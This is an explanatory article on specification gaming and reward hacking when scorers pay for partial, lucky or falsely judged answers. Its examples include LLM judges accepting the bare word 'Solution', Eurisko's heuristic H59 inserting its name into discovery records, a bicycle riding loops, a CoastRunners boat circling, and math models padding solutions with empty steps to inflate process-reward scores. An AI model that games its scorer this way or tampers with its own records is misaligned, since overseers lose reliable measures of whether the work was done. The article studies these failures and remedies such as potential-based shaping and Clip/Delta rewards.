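# Specification gaming when scorers pay for partial or lucky answers

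## What a scorer is and why paying for parts of an answer can backfire

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated measure without achieving what the people who chose the measure wanted. It is common in AI because developers train and rank their systems by score, and the score usually stands in for something harder to check. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case from training a language model to answer questions. A second language model compared each answer with a reference solution and returned yes or no. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model had stopped solving the questions and wrote only an opener such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judging model kept returning yes.

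The judging model in that run was the *scorer*, which is whatever produces the score that is treated as the truth about performance. Other scorers are answer checkers, software test suites, human markers, and reward models, which are trained to predict how good people would find an output. The *task goal* is what the designers want done, in this case correct answers to questions. Specification gaming exploits differences between what earns a high score and the task goal. When the score is used as a training reward, researchers usually call this "reward hacking".

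In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare gaming a specification to copying another student's homework, which produces the right answers but teaches the copier nothing. They also point out that an exploit is a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, since the algorithm found a high score, but a failure to someone who needs the task done. In the second case, the fault lies in the specification. Better algorithms make the problem worse because they can find loopholes that weaker ones may miss.

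The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse" when someone tries to use it for control.

### Partial, lucky and false credit

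A system can earn a score it does not deserve even when the scorer works as designed. Partial credit is score given for intermediate steps, for progress or for some of the required parts, whether or not the system completes the task. For example, an examiner gives partial credit by awarding method marks. Each award may be fair on its own, but partial credit becomes a problem when a system can score more by accumulating it than by completing the task.

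Lucky credit is a full score for a correct final answer that the system guessed, searched for or recalled instead of working out. Here too the scorer is right about what it checks, but it checks only the answer, as in a multiple-choice exam, so a guess and a derivation get the same score. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a 2026 study of science benchmarks, conjectures that if training rewards only a matching final answer, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and the reward doesn't distinguish what the paper calls a derived success from a searched one. No controlled training experiment backs the conjecture yet, though its reasoning about incentives is hard to fault.

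False credit is score that a system receives because the scorer wrongly judged that it had met a requirement, as with the one-word answers. Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten empty replies, some of them only a punctuation mark. On one set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed run, accepted the bare word "Solution" 69.2% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GPT-4o and 0.9% for Claude 4. These models are all old now, and the spread between them matters more than any one figure because it shows that false credit depends heavily on the judge. The team also took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them wrong and added them to a judge's training data, which cut false acceptances to nearly zero.

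More accurate marking would not stop a scorer from rewarding partial or lucky answers. Even without marking errors, a scorer that grades steps gives credit for partial work, and one that checks only the final answer gives credit for a lucky guess. Preventing this requires changing what the scorer rewards.

### How a scoring rule turns into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward than average. For a language model, it works roughly like this. The model in training, called the policy because it is a rule for choosing the next piece of text, writes several attempts at the same problem, and the scorer gives each attempt a number. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts scoring above the group's average become slightly more probable and those scoring below it slightly less. It repeats this on further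 problems for hundreds or thousands of updates.

In the notation of Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, training on final results looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y)],

the expected reward R for a response y to a prompt x. If the scorer also marks steps, R becomes a sum of marks, one at the end of each step. In both versions R is the only place where the designers' wishes enter the calculation. An attempt that got its number by a trick moves the weights just as far as an attempt that got the same number by solving the problem.

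If a policy produces a trick once by chance and scores above average, the update makes the trick a little more common. It then appears more often in the next round and is reinforced again, without anyone planning it or the policy having any notion of cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) bases its detection method on the premise that gaming happens when exploiting the loophole is easier than doing the task. That fits the mechanism, since an easy trick turns up early and works often.

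Choosing models by leaderboard does the same thing more slowly. Developers build several versions, compare their scores, keep the best and start the next round from there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats training, selecting among outputs and rewriting prompts as one mechanism, optimisation against a signal that represents the task badly. The three differ in which behaviours they can reach.

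Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the selection effect on Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so a company that submits twice and publishes the higher score gains rank from noise alone. Two versions that did differ scored 38 points apart.

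### A worked example

Suppose a scorer marks both the steps of a solution and the final answer, and combines them with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = w × (step marks) + (1 − w) × (final correctness).

An honest attempt gets an average step mark of 0.5 and reaches the right answer 20% of the time. An attempt padded with tidy steps that contribute little to the solution gets a step mark of 0.9 and is right 5% of the time. If step marks have weight w and the final answer has weight 1 − w, the honest attempt scores 0.2 + 0.3w on average and the padded one scores 0.05 + 0.85w.

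| Weight on steps (w) | Honest attempt | Padded attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| 3/11 (about 0.27) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The training procedure described earlier will push the policy towards padding when w is above 3/11 and towards honest work when w is below it. At w = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.4) = 3/11, the padded attempt's lead in step marks (0.4) exactly offsets its deficit in correctness (0.15) once both are weighted.

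If the problems become ten times harder, so that the honest attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the padded one 0.5%, and the step marks stay the same, the switch point in this formula drops to about 0.036. Designers most want to give credit for steps on hard problems, where even a little credit can make the padded attempt score higher on average.

This happens in real training runs. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent whose reward included a small score for correct formatting, given whether or not the answer was right. The format score climbed steadily while correctness fluctuated without a trend. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training small models, Verma (2026) describes a search agent he rewarded with a weighted sum of five terms: the correctness of the answer, its grounding in the retrieved text, and penalties for excess tool calls, repeated searches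 and malformed commands. Each term counted independently of the others. Because looking like a careful searcher was easier than answering correctly, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Both projects adopted the same fix, giving the extra marks only when the answer is correct. In the worked example, with w = 0.5 and step marks that do not depend on whether the answer is right, the honest attempt then averages 0.15 and the padded one 0.0475. The honest attempt has the higher average at every weight. The drawback is that an attempt with a wrong answer again scores nothing, however good its steps.

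### When a measure is gameable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a definition. Take a true reward, which captures the goal, and a proxy, which the system optimises. The pair is hackable, or gameable, if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

If final correctness is the true reward, the padding policy beats the honest one on the proxy at w = 0.5 but loses on the true reward. Lowering w to 0.2 ranks these two correctly but doesn't make the scorer safe. At that weight, a mildly padded policy with step marks of 0.9 and 15% correct answers would score 0.30, while the honest policy would score 0.26.

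The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic can be gamed, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot simply picks a set of rooms. Rewarding unequal parts equally can also fail, which is a risk for any checklist that counts items equally. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) than by cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3).

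Under the main theorem, once policies may act at random, every pair of rewards is gameable unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. For example, on the cleaning proxy that looked safe, a robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 and one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, even though the owner prefers the second robot.

The theorem is about whether a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, even if training may never go near it, so on its own it proves less than it seems to. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict test that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. It then counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true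 reward than the reference policy. This better matches what a developer wants to know, which is whether the optimised system is worse than the starting point.

Neither definition explains how the link between measure and goal breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant name four mechanisms:

- Regressional: whoever selects the highest scores also selects for error in the measure, as with the two identical Arena entries.
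- Extremal: strong optimisation reaches unusual cases, where the relation that held in ordinary ones no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention raises the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal, as when a policy writes longer answers because in the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) length and quality had merely shared a cause.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, knowing that someone will act on it.

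Padding is mostly the causal kind. The damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error term. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the highest scores go with worse results. A judge that gives full marks to the word "Solution" is making one of these very large errors.

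### Why designers pay for parts at all

The obvious alternative to partial credit is to reward only finished work, but a model then rarely earns a reward on hard tasks. If it makes eight attempts at a task and all eight fail, every score equals the average of zero, so no attempt stands out and the weights don't change.

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that an all-or-nothing reward can help when a model often succeeds but do little when it rarely does. The researchers trained video-generating models on puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, so that a model that rarely succeeds still gets feedback. Designers used it long before language models, including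 for a simulated bicycle and a boat-racing game.

The strongest recent results come from agents that work at a computer's command line. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *T1* that their model fully solved training tasks too rarely to learn from pass/fail scoring, so they gave it one twentieth of a point for each automatic check it passed. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of 89 command-line tasks. An earlier pass/fail run had peaked at 47.2%, but it started from a weaker model and used other tasks, so the difference is not all due to the reward. The gain is persuasive because the benchmark, unlike the training reward, counts only fully resolved tasks. The reward still needed monitoring, because agents in smaller runs dragged out their work to pass more checks. The team also screened out tasks whose checks were too weak to establish that the job was done.

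Step rewards do not always provide a signal when a model never succeeds, however. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved, even when trained with two methods that reward individual steps. Those methods value a step by how much it raises the chance of finishing, so when no attempt finishes, every step is worth zero. Taking the estimate from a stronger model produced a signal, but the small model still did not learn. Mixing in easier puzzles of the right sort worked, with rewards still given only for correct answers. Checks that count finished parts directly, as in *T1*, avoid the problem of zero-valued steps, but someone has to write them.

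Another option is to reward steps early in training and then stop. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this with video-editing agents. When the step reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, and the agents often kept gathering evidence without committing to a result. The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the task types, the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the step reward was no longer harmful, but it's not clear that it helped much.

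## Rewards for progress in early learning systems: a bicycle, a boat race and a block

Programs that learn from a score exploited loopholes long before language models existed. An early example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next). Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that the program designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982.

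Eurisko scored concepts with a number called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with how useful they had proved. The Worth of energy guns, one of the wargame's weapons, fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be safe from them. Heuristics had a Worth too, and other things being equal, the program chose to run those with a higher one. Each concept also had a creator slot, which recorded where it came from. George Johnson recounts in an article on Eurisko that every creator slot held Lenat's name at the start, but the names of heuristics gradually filled more of them.

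One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group at first couldn't see what was so good about it. Then they noticed that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had no part in the discovery. This is close to what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the stored form of its objective instead of meeting the objective.

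Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics could rewrite any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually made a small amount of code that they could not change. He gives no figures for how often the trick occurred or how well the protection worked, so the evidence is anecdotal. The reasoning behind the fix is still sound, because no scoring rule is safe if the system being scored can edit the results.

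### A bicycle that rode in circles

H59 raised its score by falsifying a record. The bicycle's scorer accurately measured what happened, but its rule for turning measurements into points was wrong.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), an article for a Danish magazine, explains that the agent received the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. At each moment it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. While it was learning to balance, its only feedback was a punishment for falling. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500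 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

The bicycle had to reach a goal 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). A bicycle that has only just learned to balance is very unlikely to get there by chance, so the designers added a reward for getting closer. At first they did not penalise moving away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles.

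For example, suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for getting further away. Riding 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points and returns it to where it started, so it can repeat the loop forever. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. The looping bicycle matches that after 100 loops and exceeds it with every loop after that. Adding a 5,000-point bonus for arriving only raises the number of loops needed to match it to 600.

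Later retellings often describe the bicycle as circling the goal. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on a method for training agents to follow instructions, does this. But a circle centred on the goal would earn no points, because the bicycle's distance from the goal would never change. To earn points, the bicycle has to follow a loop that brings it closer to the goal on one side and takes it further away on the other.

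Circling was probably also easier to learn than riding to the goal. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects examples of badly chosen rewards, describes the loop as physically stable. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) notes that the 1998 approach needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not get the bicycle to ride in a straight line. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also lists a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible.

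Penalizing retreat at the same rate as progress is rewarded reduces the loop's total reward to 10 − 10 = 0. Designers now do this routinely. In the *Goal* tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a current set of test environments, the reward at each step is a constant times the decrease in distance to the goal, which is negative when the agent moves away. Better learning algorithms can also make the progress reward unnecessary. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* cites work from about twenty years after the original in which a single agent learned to reach the target without shaping.

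### A boat that did not finish the race

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players are supposed to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

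Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. The boat, like the bicycle, could earn credit for the same progress repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their own progress reward, whereas the OpenAI researchers used the game's built-in score and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. They had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, where an agent that never finished would have ranked above people who did. The human players probably scored lower more because they were trying to finish the race than because they steered worse.

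OpenAI suggested three remedies but reported no test of any of them:

- The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish.
- People could rate the agent's attempts, and a very small number of ratings might have been enough to stop the circling.
- The agent could learn from many racing games that finishing is usually the point.

The report acknowledges a weakness in the last idea. An agent that has played many games where leaving the road matters little might wrongly assume the same in a setting where it matters a great deal.

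### A block turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 time steps, or 7.5 seconds. They compared several reward rules, and their results are good evidence that partial credit can be necessary.

| Reward | What the arm learned |
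|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | Nothing |
| Also 0.25 for lifting the first brick | To grasp the brick, very slowly |
| Also 0.125 for reaching the first brick | To grasp it sooner, but not to stack it |
| Also smaller rewards that rise as the arm nears the brick and the brick nears its place | The whole task |

The team ran into three unexpected failures while designing these rewards. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip that was useless for stacking. In another, the arm held on to the brick and did not stack it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

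A rough calculation shows how strong the second incentive can be. The arm collected reward at every time step. Suppose 100 steps remain, holding the brick earns 0.25 a step, and putting it down on the other brick means 10 steps with no reward. Holding the brick until the end earns 25 points, while a successful stack earns 90. Assuming a failed stack earns nothing, stacking is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time, which is unlikely at the start of training. If holding the brick earns 0.5 a step, the threshold rises to 56%. Raising the partial credit therefore makes the arm less likely to attempt the last step.

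In the third failure, which became the famous one, the arm flipped the brick upside down. Popov and colleagues say only that this happened because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Flipping the brick raises that face without any stacking. They add that a fuller specification would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

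The flip was less serious than summaries make it sound, because it was a bug in one part of the reward that the team found during design. Under the published rule, a grasp counts only when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, a height it can reach only if the arm is holding it. In 1,000 trials from random starting positions, the trained arm stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

The same team also trained the arm without partial credit. They started each practice attempt at some point in a successful run by an already trained controller, so the arm was often close to finishing. With those starts, a reward of 1 for stacked bricks was enough, and every training run learned the task within a million time steps. The method requires a controller, or a human demonstrator, that can already do at least part of the task.

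### Progress rewards that cancel out

Each fix so far dealt with one loophole after someone had seen it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a general rule for progress rewards. They showed that some well-known shaping bugs came from rewards that broke this rule, and they gave methods for using distances or subgoals to build rewards that follow it.

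The method starts with a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. When γ = 1, delay doesn't shrink the reward, and F is the change in potential. A move to a more promising state then adds points, and the reverse move subtracts the same number.

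To find the total effect over an attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discount each step's F and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens at every state in between. The sum telescopes, leaving only

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

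For the bicycle, let the potential Φ be 1,000 minus the distance to the goal in metres, and let γ = 1. The potential is then 0 at the start. Riding 10 metres closer to the goal earns 10 points and riding back loses them, so the loop earns nothing. When the attempt ends, whether the bicycle arrives or falls, the potential drops to zero and the agent loses any progress points it still has. The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones, leaving out any reward for arriving.

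| Ride | Approach earns points, retreat is free | Retreat costs points | Potential, set to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 600 metres towards the goal, then a fall | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 500 loops of 10 metres out and back | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Since the progress rewards add up to the same total for every ride, only the original reward can distinguish a good ride from a bad one. From any state s during the ride, the remaining progress rewards add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so they change the value of every available action by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. This still holds when chance affects the ride, because the sum is the same on every possible path and therefore on average. For rides that never end, the result holds if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, since γ^T Φ(s_T) then approaches zero.

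Adding a potential-based reward changes every policy's score from a given starting state by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This case falls under the exception that the theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows for rewards that rank all policies identically.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) also proves a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy come out best in some environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but only because of facts about that task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later identified all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the 1999 paper's. Researchers have since applied the 1999 theorem to step rewards for language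 models.

### Where the guarantee stops

The condition about the end of the attempt is easy to overlook, and the middle column of the table shows what happens without it. Subtracting points for retreat stops the loop, but a bicycle that falls after 600 metres keeps 600 points. A reckless rider that always covers 900 metres and then falls scores 900 points. A careful rider that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise falls at the start scores 500 on average, plus half of any bonus for arriving. Training therefore favours the reckless rider if the bonus is less than 800 points.

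The factor γ also matters, though less. Suppose γ is 0.99 for each metre ridden and the reward is the plain change in distance, as in Safety-Gymnasium. Riding 10 metres towards the goal and 10 back then earns about 0.9 points, because the penalty for retreating comes later and counts for less. Multiplying the new potential by γ removes this gain.

Designers often use looser protections. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moved through a network of street panoramas and earned early rewards within 200 metres of its goal. A panorama 150 metres away, for example, gave half the reward for arriving. Each panorama gave a reward only once, and only if the agent was getting closer to the goal. These limits prevent endless circling, but the paper acknowledges that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one. To make experiments with and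 without early rewards easier to compare, the paper reports only the rewards for reaching the goal, which also leaves out any extra reward from a roundabout route.

*ELLA* caps the bonus for each subtask in an attempt and subtracts all the bonuses if the attempt succeeds, so a successful attempt earns the same as it would without them. A failed attempt keeps its bonuses, so they have to be small enough that failing with many of them still earns less than succeeding.

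A more serious limit is that the theorem preserves the best policy for the original reward even when that reward is wrong. If the original reward is the CoastRunners score, adding a potential for progress around the course does not change the best policy. The boat would lose its progress points at the end, and circling in the lagoon would still score more than finishing. Eurisko's problem was also in the main score, which the heuristics could alter. By contrast, the robot arm's final reward, for stacked bricks, was right. If the team had used the height of the brick's bottom face as a potential, the arm would have gained points for flipping the brick but lost them later, and stacking would still have been the best policy.

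The theorem also doesn't guarantee that learning will be fast. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential works as an initial guess, and the agent has to unlearn a bad one. The ideal guess is the true value of each state, meaning the total reward the best policy would collect from there. With that potential, the best action gets an average reward of zero at each step and every worse action gets less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent. A poor potential can waste much of the early training. For example, one based on the height of the brick's bottom face would first steer the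 arm towards flipping the brick, even though flipping could never be the best policy.

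## A mathematics model that earned reward by adding empty steps

A language model rewarded only for correct answers to mathematics problems can get stuck in the same way as the robot arm. Designers can help by adding a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores each step of a solution, so that the first model is also rewarded for good steps. In the first detailed study of such a reward, the model learned to write more steps and solved fewer problems.

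### How a process reward model learns to mark steps

A PRM learns from examples of good and bad steps. People can label these steps, but the work is slow. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used collection needed 800,000 human labels to cover only 12,000 problems.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, produced their labels automatically. They had the language model Qwen2-7B write 16 solutions to each training question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. The same model then wrote eight continuations from each step of each solution, and a step counted as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. The PRM learned to predict these labels, so its score for a step, between 0 and 1, is roughly the chance that the step would count as correct.

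The label measures whether the model can still solve the problem from that point, not whether the step helped. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 83% at p = 0.2. A step such as "let us look at the pattern" barely changes p, so it is as likely to count as correct as a step that advances the solution. A mistaken step can also pass if one of the eight continuations happens to correct it.

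During training, the step scores r₁ to r_K of a solution with K steps join the reward for the final answer. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, the total is

5 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K.

Six steps that score 0.9 each earn more than the correct answer does. Since no step score is below zero, adding a step never lowers the total, however poor the step is.

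### A return of 146.42

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, on questions from the MathInstruct collection and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Before training, it answered 24.90% of the test questions correctly. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.58%. When the reward also included step scores, accuracy was 11.16% after the first pass through the training questions and fell further with later passes.

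Meanwhile, the solutions grew longer and had many more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence that starts 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". None of these five steps contained any mathematics, but the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Towards the end, the steps shrank to an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing".

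The solution's return, which is the sum of its rewards, was 146.42. A step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps.

The PRM gave false credit to the opening steps. It scored the final ones much more accurately, giving "ready" 0.12 and "nothing" 0.13, but under this reward even a low score is a gain. At 0.12 each, 42 steps containing only the word "ready" earn more than a correct answer. With a more accurate PRM, padding would have earned reward more slowly, but it would still have earned some unless every empty step scored exactly zero.

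The team padded a finished solution by hand to check that the incentive came from the reward and not from a quirk of this policy. They added steps such as "done" and "end", or repeated a step from the middle. Both kinds of padding earned far higher returns than the original solution.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, both of which limit how much the steps can add in total. The first, Clip, picks a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

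min(r − η, 0).

A step earns nothing if it scores above the threshold and loses points if it scores below. The second, Delta, gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The last step earns nothing, because the answer check already covers it, and the step before it keeps its own score.

The table applies both to the eight steps quoted above, treating them as a complete solution and setting η to 0.9 for illustration.

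| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Understand pattern" | 0.98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "Find known numbers" | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "Establish formula" | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 |
| "Plug numbers into formula" | 0.94 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "Solve" | 0.93 | 0 | 0.73 |
| An emoji | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.08 |
| "ready" | 0.12 | −0.78 | 0.12 |
| "nothing" | 0.13 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Total | 5.23 | −2.25 | 0.98 |

Delta's total is the score of the first step. This always happens, because the sum telescopes:

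(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁.

Adding steps after the first therefore changes nothing. "Solve" earns 0.73 because a bad step follows it, but the training method credits a step with all the reward from that step onwards. For "Solve", that is 0.73 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.93, which is its PRM score. Each step is credited with its own score, so later padding can't raise it.

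Neither Clip nor Delta fully fixes the problem. Under Clip, an empty step that the PRM scores highly no longer adds reward, but it doesn't lose any either, as the first five rows show. Delta's total depends on the score of the first step, which the policy chooses. The potential-based rewards used for shaping look similar, but their total depends only on the starting point, which the agent doesn't choose. Suppose one opening scores 1 and leads to a correct answer 30% of the time, while another scores 0 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 5, both earn 2.5 on average, so training would not favor the opening that more often leads to a correct answer.

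In practice, the repairs prevented the collapse. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B on MATH:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| With raw step scores, first pass | 11.16% |
| With standardised step scores, second pass | 29.66% |
| With standardised step scores, fifth pass | 12.36% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% |

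It's less clear that the repaired step scores help enough to justify training a second model and running it on every step. The team trained six models of up to 7 billion parameters with and without the scores. When each model gave its single most likely answer, the change in MATH accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.42 points to a gain of 0.86. When the team sampled answers with some randomness, all six models gained between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

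### Why averaging does not stop the padding

A simpler fix is to divide the sum by the number of steps. The average cannot exceed 1, so a return of 146.42 is impossible. Some recent methods still use averaging. To reduce reward hacking, for example, *rePIRL* (2026) uses average step rewards when it trains its PRM.

But padding can still raise an average. If 8 steps out of 10 are good, the solution scores 0.8. Adding 10 trivial steps that the PRM also marks as good makes it 18 out of 20, or 0.9. The two bad steps are still there but count for half as much.

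Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the general rule. If a solution has k steps with an average score of a, then adding m steps with an average score of b changes the result by

m / (k + m) × (b − a).

In the example, the gain is 10/20 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. Padding raises the reward exactly when the added steps score above the existing average, so a flawless solution gains nothing and worse solutions gain more.

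Whether padding works therefore depends on how the particular PRM scores empty steps. Shihab and colleagues took solutions from a set of 4,687 and added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, without changing the answers. They then counted how often the score rose by more than a tenth. This happened in 47.6% of cases for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 22.4% for Math-Shepherd and 1.9% for a PRM from the RLHFlow project. Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly because it tended to score the restatements below the original steps. The RLHFlow PRM's scores had little to do with correctness, so its low figure is less reassuring than it looks. These tests used simple, fixed padding, whereas a policy in training can search for the kind of padding that its own PRM scores highest.

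That search took place in the experiments of Rahman and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a PRM that wrote out an assessment of each step and ended with a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (verdict, 0 or 1).

As training went on, the reward and the number of steps rose together. One problem was to find the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 updates, the model solved it in 19 steps. After 270 updates, it used 39, with separate steps for remarks such as 97 being another number in base b. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70.

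On problems that the model already solves reliably, small rewards for extra steps can have a large effect, because the training program subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem and divides by the group's spread. Suppose a group consists of the short and long solutions, and the PRM marks two steps as wrong in each. The share of correct steps rises from 17/19 in the short solution to 37/39 in the long one, and the reward rises from 0.958 to 0.979. The verdict is the same for both, so it cancels, and dividing by the spread turns the remaining difference of 0.02 into −1 for the short solution and +1 for the long one. If the group were instead one wrong attempt and one right one, they would receive the same two numbers.

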